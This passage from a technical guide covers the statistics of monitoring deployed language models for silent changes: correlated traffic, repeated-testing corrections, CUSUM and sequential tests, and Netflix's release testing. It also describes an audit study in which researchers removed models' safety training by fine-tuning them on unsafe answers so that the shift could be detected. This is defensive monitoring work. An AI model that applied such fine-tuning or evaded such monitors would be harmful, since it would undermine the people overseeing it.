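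Climate researchers have a similar problem, because warm days tend to follow warm days. Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, measured how this correlation affects the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. In the study's artificial data, each day's value was r times the previous day's value plus fresh random noise, so r set the correlation between neighbouring days. At correlations common in daily temperature records, the standard test gave a false alarm in roughly 30 to 50 percent of comparisons.

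A common correction replaces the sample size n with an effective sample size,

n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

With r = 0.6, 10,000 values count as 2,500. Lanzante found that this adjustment made the test too strict, with error rates of about 5 to 10 percent from missed differences. A likely reason is that D depends only on whether each score falls at or below a value, and those yes-or-no results are less correlated than the scores. For bell-curve scores with this r, the formula corrects for a fourfold increase in variance, but the variance of the share below the median increases only about threefold.

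The study also compared neighbouring 20-year periods of daily temperatures from Central Park in New York. The standard test raised false alarms about 25 percent of the time when judged against simulated critical values, and the test using the effective sample size missed differences about 15 percent of the time. Lanzante recommends the simulated values and supplies them in a form that others can use, which earlier work, including a 1978 paper by Weiss, had not done. They hold only for data in which each value depends on the one before it in this simple way, so they aren't suitable for monitoring traffic with daily and weekly cycles.

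Picking outputs at random from across the day breaks up the runs, but it doesn't remove variation that affects the whole day's outputs. Suppose that news, deadlines and holidays make the share of scores below the usual median vary from day to day with a standard deviation of one percentage point. With 10,000 outputs a day, the difference in that share alone exceeds the critical value in 22 percent of comparisons between two days. With 100,000 outputs a day, this rises to 67 percent, because the critical value shrinks while the daily variation stays the same.

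### Which remedies an operator or a customer can use

The model's operator controls which version answers each request, while an outside customer controls only its own application. The customer usually knows its users, however, and can read their requests.

| Remedy | What it corrects | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrent control | Mix shifts and daily swings | Operators, and customers with their own copy of an open-weight model |
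| Same-weekday reference | The weekly cycle | Both |
| Reweighting, or testing within request types | Shifts between the types | Anyone allowed to classify the requests |
| Resampling whole users | Several outputs per user | Anyone who can tell users apart |
| Resampling whole days or weeks | Daily swings | Anyone with enough history |
| Threshold from past gaps | All ordinary variation, roughly | Anyone with enough history |

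### Keeping the old version running

The most reliable remedy is a concurrent control, in which the operator keeps the old version running and sends it a random share of incoming requests. Both versions then receive the same mix of requests, apart from chance, so a difference between their scores points to the change of version. Netflix tests new software releases in a similar way.

The share of requests sent to the old version can be small. If a service receives 100,000 requests a day and the old version answers 5 percent of them, the samples of 5,000 and 95,000 give a critical value of 0.020, the same as two samples of 9,500 each. Running both versions requires a second set of hardware, and some users keep getting the old version.

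If the operator randomises individual requests between versions, one version will have to continue from the other's answers in long conversations. Assigning each user to one version avoids this, but it puts all of a user's outputs in the same sample, so the test has to allow for the correlation between them.

A concurrent control also misses any change that affects both versions. If a faulty update to the serving software makes both worse, their scores shift together and the test finds no difference between them. The operator therefore still needs to compare current scores with earlier ones.

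Customers rarely have this option, because a provider that changes a model silently does not offer the old version alongside the new one. If the model's weights are public, a customer can run its own copy and send it a share of the requests. The copy's scores may differ from the provider's from the start because the serving software is different, so the customer has to check whether the gap grows. Other customers can use fixed prompts or the corrections described below, all of which rely on past data.

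### Comparing like with like

The simplest correction is to compare Tuesday with the same hours on earlier Tuesdays. This removes the weekly cycle but leaves slower drift and one-off events. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on Tuesday 14 April 2026, just before the US tax filing deadline, as on an average day in May. If tax questions normally make up 0.5% of requests, their share would have risen by 3.5 percentage points to 4%, and an ordinary Tuesday would be a poor reference.

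The age of the reference matters too. If one kind of request grows by four percentage points of traffic a month and its scores differ from the rest by a gap of 0.5, a month-old reference produces a true gap of 0.02, just above the critical value for samples of 10,000. A week-old reference produces a gap of only about 0.005. But replacing the reference every week also hides a gradual decline in the model, so it is worth keeping an older one as well.

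Reweighting corrects for changes in the mix of requests. The monitor sorts requests into types and weights the current outputs so that each type counts as much as it did in the reference sample. In the example with long and short answers, each long answer gets a weight of 0.30/0.35, or 0.86, and each short one gets 0.70/0.65, or 1.08. If the model hasn't changed, the true gap after weighting is zero. The standard critical value doesn't apply to weighted data, so the monitor has to find a new one by resampling.

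Weighting the current outputs to match the reference mix reduces the effective sample size, and the reduction grows as the mix moves further from the reference. If each type has share q in the reference sample and p in the current one, n weighted current outputs are worth roughly n/Σ(q²/p) unweighted ones, where the sum is over types.

| Long-answer requests, reference to current | What 10,000 current outputs are worth |
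|---|---|
| 30% to 35% | 9,900 |
| 30% to 60% | 7,300 |
| 30% to 1% | 1,100 |

In the last case, 100 long answers have to stand in for 3,000. If a type disappears altogether, no weighting can replace it.

Testing each type separately avoids weights but leaves less data for each test. With ten types of 1,000 outputs each and a correction for running ten tests, the critical value is 0.077 for each type, compared with 0.019 for all 10,000 outputs together. A gap of 0.05 that affects every type equally would be obvious in the pooled data but hard to see in any single type. If just one type had a gap of 0.15, testing that type would reveal it, but pooling would shrink it to 0.015 and make it hard to see. A compromise is to rank the scores within each type and pool the ranks, as with fixed prompts.

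*Context-Aware Drift Detection* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) presents a more general method for contexts that vary continuously, such as the time of day. It compares reference and current data only where their contexts are similar, and averages the differences over the contexts that occur in the current data. To get a p-value, it randomly relabels each item with a probability that depends on the item's context, because ordinary shuffling would lose the link between context and label. For example, if the current data come mostly from the night, a night-time item is more likely to be labelled "current".

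In their simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts gave ordinary two-sample tests far too many false alarms, while the new method stayed accurate. A simpler approach, which picks reference data to match the current contexts, also did well there. But it has to estimate how common each context is, and in two harder experiments errors in those estimates made its false-alarm rate unreliable. In one of them the problem grew with the sample size, because larger samples made the test better at detecting the mismatch those errors left. The new method was also better at finding local changes. It detected the change more often than an ordinary test when one or two of six groups of images had changed, and did equally well when three or more had. The new method doesn't use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, but the same relabelling would work with a version of D computed within contexts.

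These corrections depend on the choice of types. If the share of coding requests stays the same but users move from short questions to whole programs, a single "coding" type won't correct for that shift. The classifier has to stay frozen, and it should read only the request. If it also reads the answer, a change in the model can move requests from one type to another, and the comparison can miss the change.

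Privacy can limit an operator more than a customer. Aubakirova and colleagues report that OpenRouter classifies only about 0.25 percent of prompts, from users who agreed to this in exchange for lower prices. At that rate, an operator needs 4 million requests to get 10,000 classified prompts, and the users who agree may not be typical.

### Resampling whole users or whole days

A permutation test can account for clusters if it shuffles users instead of individual outputs. All of a user's outputs then move together from one sample to the other, so the gaps between shuffled samples contain the same extra noise as the observed gap. If a user appears in both samples, the test swaps that user's two groups of outputs with probability 1/2.

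If each sample contains 10 outputs from each of 1,000 users, and outputs from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, adjusting for that correlation raises the critical value from 0.019 to about 0.026. The 10,000 outputs are then equivalent to about 5,300 independent ones. Keeping only one output per user would also restore the false-alarm rate, but it would leave 1,000 outputs per sample and raise the critical value to 0.061.

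Shuffling users works poorly when a few clients send most of the traffic, because that leaves few large groups to shuffle. It can also miss links between accounts. Nixon and colleagues saw many users of one model become active at the same time, and suggest that some people may spread their requests over several accounts to get around platform limits. A test that treats those accounts as separate users will still raise too many false alarms.

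The same idea works for daily swings if the monitor shuffles whole days, but this takes a lot of history. With one current day and 20 reference days, there are 21 ways to choose the current day, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. With fewer reference days, the test could never raise an alarm at the 5 percent level. If Tuesdays can be compared only with other Tuesdays, collecting 20 reference days takes 20 weeks, and by then the slow drift in users' requests may also be a problem.

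Neighbouring days also resemble each other, so shuffling single days may understate the variation. Shuffling whole weeks preserves the weekly cycle and most of the resemblance between neighbouring days. But the monitor has to wait for a full current week of data, and it needs 20 reference weeks before it can raise an alarm based on one current week.

### Setting the threshold from past gaps

A monitor can also use past gaps between comparable days, instead of theory, to decide when a gap is large enough to raise an alarm. If it has 99 past gaps, nothing has changed, and each of the 100 gaps including today's is equally likely to be the largest, then today's gap has a 1 percent chance of being the largest. Raising an alarm whenever today's gap is the largest therefore gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. With 19 past gaps, the rate is 5 percent.

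This accounts for shifts in the traffic mix, clusters and daily swings at once, without requiring user identities or request types. I would start with it for a customer that has a few months of logs. The monitor should use the same number of outputs every day, because smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance.

Setting the threshold to allow for ordinary daily variation makes the test less sensitive. Suppose again that the share below the median swings by one percentage point from day to day. A threshold that only 5 percent of ordinary comparisons of this share exceed is 0.031 with 10,000 outputs a day and still 0.028 with 100,000. A regression with a true gap of 0.02 would usually go undetected, however many outputs the service produces. Cobb and Van Looveren make the same objection to the common practice of reducing a detector's sensitivity until the unwanted alarms stop.

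The history may also contain silent changes, which raise the threshold. Dropping the largest past gaps is risky because some of them may be ordinary swings that will happen again. Results from a fixed prompt set run over the same months can help distinguish silent changes from ordinary swings. Chauvin and colleagues, who tracked APIs with repeated identical requests, set a threshold of 12 standard deviations, but signals in live traffic are rarely that strong.

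### When the model changes what users ask

A model's answers affect which requests users send, but reweighting treats the mix of requests as independent of the model. If a model starts cutting its answers short, people will ask it to continue, and the logs will contain more short follow-up requests. If it gets worse at programming, some programmers will leave. Reweighting restores the old share of coding requests, which hides their departure from the comparison even though it may be the clearest sign of a regression.

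Users move between models quickly. Aubakirova and colleagues found that use of open-weight models spiked when major new ones came out, and that the gains lasted beyond the first weeks. Zhang and colleagues write that new releases and changes in availability can redirect traffic at short notice. These were public events, so they don't show how users respond to a silent change, but they make it plausible that users would respond to one.

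The effect can even reverse the result within one type of request. Suppose half of all coding requests are hard, and a model solves 60 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones, or 75 percent overall. An update lowers its success on hard requests to 50 percent. Disappointed users take their hard problems elsewhere, until only 20 percent of coding requests are hard. The model now solves 82 percent of the coding requests it receives, so comparing marks within the "coding" type would show an improvement.

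Testing the requests as well as the answers therefore makes sense. The monitor can compare the shares of request types, the lengths of requests and how often users repeat a request. A shift in these doesn't prove that the model has changed, since a holiday could also cause it. Comparing only the first request in each conversation excludes follow-ups, but disappointing answers in earlier conversations may still change what users ask for.

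An operator with a concurrent control can test whether the new version changes what users ask by randomly assigning users to the two versions and keeping them there for several weeks. News and holidays affect both groups alike, so if the groups come to differ in what they ask for, or in how many users stop asking, by more than chance explains, the new version is the cause. In this comparison, the operator should not reweight the requests to give both groups the same mix, because that would hide part of the update's effect.

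## Testing every day without constant false alarms

A silent change can happen on any day, so a monitor has to keep testing, and each test can raise a false alarm. Suppose a monitor compares new outputs with new reference outputs every day at the 5 percent level, and the model never changes. It will raise 0.05 × 365, or about 18, false alarms a year on average. The chance of at least one within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent.

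Testing several scores each day raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent scores, each tested at the 5 percent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent every day. Real scores are somewhat correlated, which lowers this figure, but few teams would keep investigating alarms that came every third day.

### Why false alarms come in runs

These figures assume that the daily tests are independent. Most monitors collect one reference sample and reuse it, which breaks that assumption. With n reference scores and m current scores, the difference between the two samples' shares at any score has one part of its variance proportional to 1/n, from the reference, and another proportional to 1/m, from the day's outputs. Only the second part is new each day. The differences on two days therefore have a correlation of

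(1/n) / (1/n + 1/m) = m/(n + m).

This is one half for equal samples, and one eleventh if the reference is ten times as large as the daily sample.

The false-alarm rate is still 5 percent a day when averaged over all possible reference samples, but a monitor uses the same reference sample every day. With 1,000 scores, one reference sample in 20 differs from the model's true distribution by 0.043 or more. If it differs by that much near the median, a daily sample of 1,000 will raise a false alarm at least 13 percent of the time, or about 48 times a year. Other reference samples produce hardly any false alarms. The chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is therefore below 79 percent, but false alarms tend to come in runs, which look like a lasting change in the model.

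A larger reference sample reduces the problem. It also helps to collect a second reference sample at the same time as the first and save it for comparison with suspicious outputs, since the first sample's flukes are unlikely to recur in the second.

Comparing each day with the day before avoids a frozen reference but creates a different dependence between tests. With equal sample sizes, neighbouring comparisons have a correlation of −1/2, because the day they share is the current sample in one and the reference in the next. One odd day can therefore set off two alarms, but a lasting change can be detected only on its first day, because it is part of the reference from then on.

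### Testing a growing sample again and again

Some monitors add each day's outputs to the current sample and test the whole sample again. Successive tests then share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than if each test used only new outputs. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how quickly they accumulate, including the probability of a significant result within the first 50 tests. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these probabilities for comparing the averages of two groups at equally spaced intervals, and notes that they are broadly similar for other kinds of data.

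| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of a false alarm, new outputs each time | Chance of a false alarm, growing sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 53% |

With unlimited tests, the chance reaches 100 percent in both columns.

If the number of tests is fixed in advance, using a stricter significance level for each test can keep the overall false-alarm rate at its intended value. Pocock's levels are 1.58 percent for five tests and 1.06 percent for ten. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson had already published nearly the same figure for ten tests, 1.07 percent, and stressed that a trial's protocol should state the number and timing of the tests.

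Pocock applies the correction to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, with five planned analyses. At the last analysis, the difference in response rates had a p-value below 5 percent but above the corrected threshold of 1.58 percent, so the investigators could not declare either treatment better. An analyst who ignored the four earlier analyses would have declared one better.

### What a stricter level costs

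The simplest way to control false alarms over many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted overall false-alarm rate by the number of tests. The chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, so the correction works even if the tests depend on each other, for example because they share a reference.

For an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent over 30 daily tests, each test uses a significance level of 0.05/30, or 0.17 percent. This raises the constant in the critical value from 1.358 to 1.88. The sample size needed to detect a given gap grows roughly with the square of the constant.

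| What the 5% covers | Level for each test | Constant | Outputs needed, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 5% | 1.358 | 1 |
| 30 days | 0.17% | 1.88 | 1.9 times |
| 365 days | 0.014% | 2.19 | 2.6 times |
| 365 days and ten scores | 0.0014% | 2.44 | 3.2 times |

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of tests because the constant depends on the logarithm of the significance level. Running 3,650 tests instead of one requires only about three times as many outputs per sample.

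A 5 percent chance of any false alarm in a year amounts to about one false alarm every 20 years, which is stricter than most teams need. A team willing to investigate one false alarm a year can run each daily test at a significance level of 1/365, or 0.27 percent. The constant is then 1.82, and the sample must be 1.8 times as large as for a daily test at 5 percent.

A monitor can also require more than one significant result before raising an alarm. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) combines this rule with a limit on A, the sum of the tests' significance levels. An unchanged model produces A significant results on average, so the chance of r or more is at most A/r. A monitor that requires two significant results within 30 days can therefore run each test at 0.33 percent instead of 0.17 percent and keep the overall false alarm rate at 5 percent. Like the Bonferroni correction,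 this bound holds for any dependence between the days.

### One schedule, seven rules

Several other rules balance false alarms against detection speed. To compare them, suppose a monitor scores 550 outputs a day and compares them with a reference sample so large that the daily tests are practically independent. The scores follow a bell curve, and an update shifts it by 0.1 standard deviations, which creates a true gap of 0.04. An ordinary daily test at the 5 percent level has about a 50 percent chance of detecting this shift and about a 17 percent chance of detecting a shift half as large.

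The table gives approximate averages, counting the day of the update as day one and, for weekly pooling, treating the update as equally likely to arrive on any day of the week.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Days to detect a shift of 0.1 | Days to detect a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily test at 5% | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Daily test at 0.27% | 1 | 8 | 50 |
| Daily test, Bonferroni over a year | 0.05 | 40 | Over a year |
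| Two alarms in a row at 5% | 0.9 | 6 | 43 |
| Weekly pooled test at 1.9% | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| CUSUM of daily p-values | 1 | 4 | 21 |
| CUSUM of the share below the reference median | 1 | 4 | 11 |

Requiring two alarms in a row works well in this example because the days are independent. If the probability of an alarm each day is p, the average wait for two in a row is (1 + p)/p² days, which is 420 days at 5 percent and 6 days at 50 percent. If an unlucky reference sample raises the daily false-alarm rate to 13 percent, the average wait for a false pair falls to 67 days, or more than five false alarms a year.

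Weekly pooling runs one test on all 3,850 outputs from a week. It detects small changes much better than any of the daily tests with a similar false-alarm rate, but even a large change goes undetected until the end of the week.

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up evidence from day to day and discards it when the evidence turns. A monitor can apply it to p-values as follows:

1. Convert the day's p-value to the point on a standard bell curve that it would leave above it. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.645, and one of 0.5 becomes 0.
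2. Subtract an allowance, here 0.8, so that ordinary days usually lower the total.
3. Add the result to the running total, and reset the total to zero if it falls below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, here 2.7, which gives about one false alarm a year.

Suppose the p-values on five successive days are 0.40, 0.06, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.10. The totals after each day are 0, 0.75, 1.30, 2.38 and 2.86, so the chart raises an alarm on the fifth day. Only one of the five tests was significant at the 5 percent level, and none came close to the 0.27 percent level.

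For the smaller shift, though, a CUSUM of p-values is slower than weekly pooling. Each p-value reflects the largest gap at any score, and on an ordinary day the location of that gap is random. Adding up p-values loses the location, while pooling the outputs reduces the noise and makes a small gap that stays at the same score easier to detect. A CUSUM of one fixed quantity, such as the daily share of scores below the reference median, keeps the gap's location and direction. It detects both shifts at least as quickly as any other rule in the table that gives one false alarm a year, but it will miss a change in spread that leaves the median unchanged.

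This monitor could reasonably run a weekly pooled Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to detect changes of any shape and a daily CUSUM to detect changes quickly. Together they would raise about two false alarms a year.

### Limiting the share of alarms that are false

A company that monitors many models may care more about the share of its alarms that are false than about avoiding every false alarm. The false discovery rate is the average of that share, counted as zero when there are no alarms. Suppose a company runs 200 tests a day, on ten scores from each of 20 models. At the 5 percent level, it would average ten false alarms a day if nothing had changed. If 20 of the tests concern real changes and all 20 detect them, a false discovery rate of 5 percent allows about one false alarm in addition to the 20 correct ones.

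The original procedures need all the p-values at once, so they suit a day's batch of tests. Online procedures handle an endless stream of tests. They start with a small allowance for error, use part of it on each test and regain some with each alarm, so the significance level for each test depends on the earlier results.

Online false discovery rate control helps little when monitoring a single model. While the model is unchanged, every alarm is false, so the false discovery rate equals the probability of raising any alarm. Keeping it at 5 percent is as strict as a Bonferroni correction. Chauvin and colleagues' tracking suggested a little under one change per endpoint per year, so long periods without a change are normal, and the error budget runs low during them.

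If the reference is frozen, one real change will set off true alarms day after day until someone replaces the reference. Each alarm restores some of the budget, which loosens the significance level for the other scores and models. Counting a run of alarms about the same change as one discovery avoids this.

### A test that allows any number of looks

A sequential test lets a monitor look after every output, for as long as it likes, without planning the number of looks. Howard and Ramdas (2021), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, developed a sequential version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. With t scores in each sample and an overall false-alarm rate of 5 percent, it raises an alarm as soon as

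D > 1.7 · √((ln ln(et) + 8.86)/t),

where ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The guarantee covers the whole future at once: if the model never changes, the probability that D ever crosses this boundary is at most 5 percent. An ordinary critical value offers that protection at only one sample size. If the two distributions do differ, the sequential test is certain to raise an alarm eventually, however small the true gap.

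The double logarithm accounts for occasional large gaps between a sample's distribution function and the true one. The gap shrinks roughly like 1/√t as the sample grows, but its peaks shrink slightly more slowly. Smirnov proved in 1944 that, for a continuous distribution, the highest peaks keep returning to about √(ln ln t/(2t)). Any boundary of the form constant/√t will therefore eventually be crossed, so unlimited testing at a fixed level always ends in a false alarm. A valid boundary has to shrink slightly more slowly than 1/√t.

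Repeated testing raises the boundary only slightly. In their proof, Howard and Ramdas divide time into periods that each end when the sample has grown by a fixed factor, for instance at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 scores. Samples within one period share much of their data, so a single inequality covers every test in it. Each period gets a share of the 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and the shares shrink quickly enough for the total to stay finite. By the time the sample reaches t, only about ln t periods have passed, and dividing the 5 percent among them adds a term of about ln(ln t) to the boundary, which is 2.1 at 1,000 scores and 2.7 at a million.

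The test still needs far more outputs than a single planned test.

| Scores in each sample | Critical value, one planned test | Sequential boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.178 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.057 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0058 |

The boundary is about three times as high as the threshold for a planned test, so detecting the same gap takes roughly nine times as many outputs. For a true gap of 0.05, the boundary falls to the size of the gap at about 13,000 scores per sample, compared with 1,480 for a planned test. For a much larger gap of 0.5, it does so at about 120 scores, and the monitor can stop there.

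Howard and Ramdas describe their bound as only about twice as wide as the fixed-sample one, but that comparison is for a single sample. For two samples, they add the separate bounds, which allows for both samples having the maximum error in opposite directions. The ordinary two-sample test has a narrower bound because it accounts for independent errors partly cancelling.

This makes the Bonferroni correction surprisingly competitive with the sequential test. At 10,000 scores per sample, the sequential boundary corresponds to a constant of 4.02 in the ordinary critical value. A Bonferroni correction for a million looks, one after each pair of outputs, gives a constant of 2.96 under Wei and Dudley's inequality, which holds for equal samples of at least 458 scores. A monitor that looks once a day should therefore use the Bonferroni correction. The sequential test is more useful when no one can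 set a maximum number of looks in advance, when looks begin with very small samples, or when the two samples grow at different rates.

Its separate bounds also suit a frozen reference. The monitor can split the 5 percent evenly between an ordinary bound on the reference sample, which it draws only once, and the sequential bound on the current outputs. With 100,000 reference scores and 10,000 current ones, the boundary is then 0.033, and the guarantee already accounts for the chance that the reference sample is unrepresentative.

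The sequential test is slow to detect a change that arrives late. It pools all outputs since it started, so outputs from before the change dilute the gap. Suppose an operator runs the old and new versions side by side and scores 550 outputs a day from each. If the new version differs from the start by a gap of 0.05, the test detects it after about 24 days. If the difference appears only after 100 days, detection takes about 62 days from then. Restarting the test every month would limit the dilution but add at most 0.6 false alarms a year.

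### Netflix's software releases

*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how Netflix uses this test. Before releasing a new version of its app to everyone, Netflix gives it to a random group of users while a control group keeps the old one. Netflix had been using tests designed to be run once, but developers ran them repeatedly to catch problems early.

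In a simulation, Lindon and colleagues drew two streams of numbers from the same distribution and tested them at the 5 percent level after every new pair, up to 5,000 pairs. In 100 repetitions, the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised 64 false alarms, the Mann–Whitney test (also called the Wilcoxon test) raised 57, and the sequential test raised none. The sequential test's actual false-alarm rate over 5,000 pairs is well below 5 percent because its bounds are loose and part of the 5 percent is reserved for later tests.

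The original sequential test ends only with an alarm, so it would usually run forever on a harmless update. Lindon and colleagues added a second way to stop. The developer chooses a tolerance τ, the largest true gap that would not matter in practice. If b is the boundary at the current sample size, the true gap lies within b of the observed gap D at every look, with at least 95 percent confidence overall. That leaves three possibilities:

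- If D > b, the true gap is above zero, so the test raises an alarm.
- If D + b < τ, the true gap is below the tolerance, so the test ends and the release can proceed.
- Otherwise, the test continues.

One of the first two must happen once b has fallen below τ/2, so the maximum length of the test is known in advance. It is about 13,000 outputs from each version for a tolerance of 0.1, and about 52,000 for 0.05.

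The first of their two case studies concerned the delay between pressing play and the start of the video. The p-value fell below 1 percent after about 65 seconds, and Netflix halted the release. At 100 seconds, the 99 percent confidence interval was 11 to 255 milliseconds for the increase in the median delay and 51 to 635 milliseconds for the increase at the 75th percentile. Netflix could therefore detect the slowdown well before it could estimate its size precisely.

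In the second case, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. A video that never starts has no delay to measure, so the developers tested the time between successful starts. Videos started less often in the new version, and the p-value fell below 1 percent after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier approach would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

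Netflix reached these speeds because so many people press play every minute. A customer who scores 550 outputs a day would need weeks to collect as much data as Netflix collects in about a minute. An operator of a popular AI model has comparable traffic and could use the same design with a concurrent control, for example to compare answer lengths or the time between refusals.

The test on times between events assumes a steady rate of events. Lindon and colleagues consider this reasonable for a test that lasts seconds, but not for rarely used devices, where tests run long enough for usage to change. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, offer a sequential test that doesn't need this assumption. If each version serves a random half of the requests and both refuse equally often, the next refusal is equally likely to come from either version at any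 time of day. The test therefore checks whether the record of which version each refusal came from looks like a sequence of fair coin tosses. Both versions must run at the same time, so the test can't compare this month's refusals with last month's.

### An audit that tolerates small changes

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, ICLR 2025) presents a sequential test for language models. It works as a series of bets against the claim that the model is unchanged, and does not use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

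The imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. For each prompt, the original model and the current one both answer, and a grader gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, converts each score to a number between −½ and ½. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / e^ε,

where ε is the tolerance, zero if no change is acceptable. The network trains on earlier prompts to find a conversion that makes the wealth grow, so it gradually learns which scores have become more or less common.

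If the model has not changed, the two scores have the same distribution, and no conversion chosen in advance can make the wealth grow on average. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The test raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20. If φ were 0.1 for every original score and −0.1 for every current one, each prompt would multiply the wealth by 1.2, and the alarm would come after 17 prompts.

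Richter and colleagues tested Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each on unsafe answers to remove its safety training, saved ten versions along the way, and scored the toxicity of the answers with Perspective API, an automatic grader. With up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected the versions closest to the original Llama 3 in almost 80 percent of trials. It needed fewer prompts to detect the more distant versions. When they compared each original model with itself, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent.

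They also ran an ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test after every 25 prompts, up to 4,000, on unchanged models. It raised false alarms in 8.3 percent of trials for Llama 3 and Gemma and in none for Mistral. The betting test raised them in 4.2 percent of trials for Llama 3 and in none for the other two. With only 24 trials per model, that is four false alarms against one, too few to show a difference between the tests. Four in 72 is also far below the rate of around 40 percent that Pocock's figures suggest for 160 looks. A likely explanation is that both samples contained answers to the same prompts, which makes the standard critical value too high. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often repeated testing causes false alarms when a monitor's prompts vary.

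The tolerance lets an auditor ignore changes that are real but unimportant. It limits the "neural net distance", the largest average difference between the two models' converted scores that any permitted network could produce. Richter and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance by example. In one experiment, they measured a distance of 0.0038 between Llama 3 at its usual settings and Llama 3 at a higher temperature with other sampling settings changed. They then trained five versions of Llama 3, each on a different group of tasks mostly unrelated to toxicity, such as writing code or rewriting questions. The test detected all five versions at low tolerances, but detected each less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance. The most toxic version, trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained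 to refuse less.

For translation, the test allowed as much change as adding worked examples to the prompt would cause. Worked examples raised Llama 3's average score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya 23, a multilingual model, averaged 0.297. The test nearly always detected the switch from Llama 3 to Aya 23 after 100 prompts.

The same rule gave a different result with larger models. Worked examples raised the average mark of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, and the larger Aya scored 0.123. In ten trials of up to 600 prompts, the test raised no alarm over a switch that improved the average mark by more than half. The test worked as specified, but it could also have missed a fall of the same size. A tolerance should therefore be based on the harm that users would accept, and not just on the effect of a prompt change.

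The distance is also hard to estimate. For two of the altered Llama 3 versions, the estimate was still rising as the network got more training data when the researchers ran out of prompts. So the same tolerance can be strict or lenient, depending on the network and the amount of data.

A positive tolerance also makes the test slower to detect late changes. Until the model changes, the network has no difference to bet on, and dividing by e^ε slowly reduces the wealth. With a tolerance of 0.0038, the wealth falls to about 0.02 after 1,000 prompts without a change. A later change must then multiply it by nearly 900 to cause an alarm, instead of by 20, so this test also needs regular restarts.

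### Which guarantees still need i.i.d. scores

Correcting for repeated testing does not fix problems with the test itself. If correlated outputs or changing requests cause false alarms, a Bonferroni correction will only reduce their number. The rules also differ in what they require from one check to the next.

| Method | Scores within a check | From one check to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, repeated significance | Whatever the daily test needs | Any dependence |
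| Two alarms in a row, CUSUM of p-values | Whatever the daily test needs | Independent days |
| Howard and Ramdas's test | i.i.d. within each sample | The same distribution throughout |
| Lindon and Malek's test | Random assignment to versions that run together | Rates may vary if they vary equally for both |
| Richter and colleagues' test | i.i.d. pairs of scores | The same distribution throughout |

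Howard and Ramdas's test does not require the two samples to be independent of each other, because it bounds each separately. A monitor can therefore send the same randomly drawn prompts to both versions without raising the false-alarm rate above 5 percent.

The proof for the betting test assumes that all pairs of scores come from the same distribution. With zero tolerance, though, the false-alarm guarantee holds as long as the two scores within each pair have the same distribution given everything that came before, because each bet is then fair. If both models answer each new request independently, this remains true when the mix of requests changes, because it changes for both. The argument fails if the monitor compares today's answers with stored answers to last month's requests. It also fails if an audit reuses stored answers that the network has already trained on, because the network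 can then fit random quirks in those answers.

Ordinary monitoring fits these assumptions poorly, so it is worth running the complete testing schedule on a model known to be unchanged. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls this a null test and finds few counterparts in earlier work. The closest is a 2023 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported that the same version gave different answers in 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases when asked again.

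A short null test can reveal a badly inflated false-alarm rate but can't confirm a very low one. To show with 95 percent confidence that a daily test raises at most one false alarm a year, a monitor would need about 1,100 independent comparisons with no alarms. That would take three years at one a day, but someone with a private copy of an open-weight model could run them much faster.

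## Other tests that detect more for the same cost

Stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but don't extract more information from each answer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the rank of one number per answer. Other methods use more of each answer, read the model's probabilities directly, or use prompts on which even a tiny change to the model alters the answer.

| Method | What it compares | What it needs | Requests per check |
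|---|---|---|---|
| Cramér–von Mises and Anderson–Darling tests | The same scores | Text | Up to about a third fewer than Kolmogorov–Smirnov for a shifted bell curve |
| Kernel test | The tokens at each position in the answer | Text | 250 |
| Log-probability tracking | The probabilities of the first token | Log probabilities | 1 an hour, pooled over 24 hours |
| Near-tie prompts | The first token, where two are about equally likely | Text at temperature zero | 15 |
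| Endpoint fingerprints | The first token on a fixed prompt set | Text | 800 |
| Choice prompts | Picks from a short list | Text | 250 |

### A different statistic on the same scores

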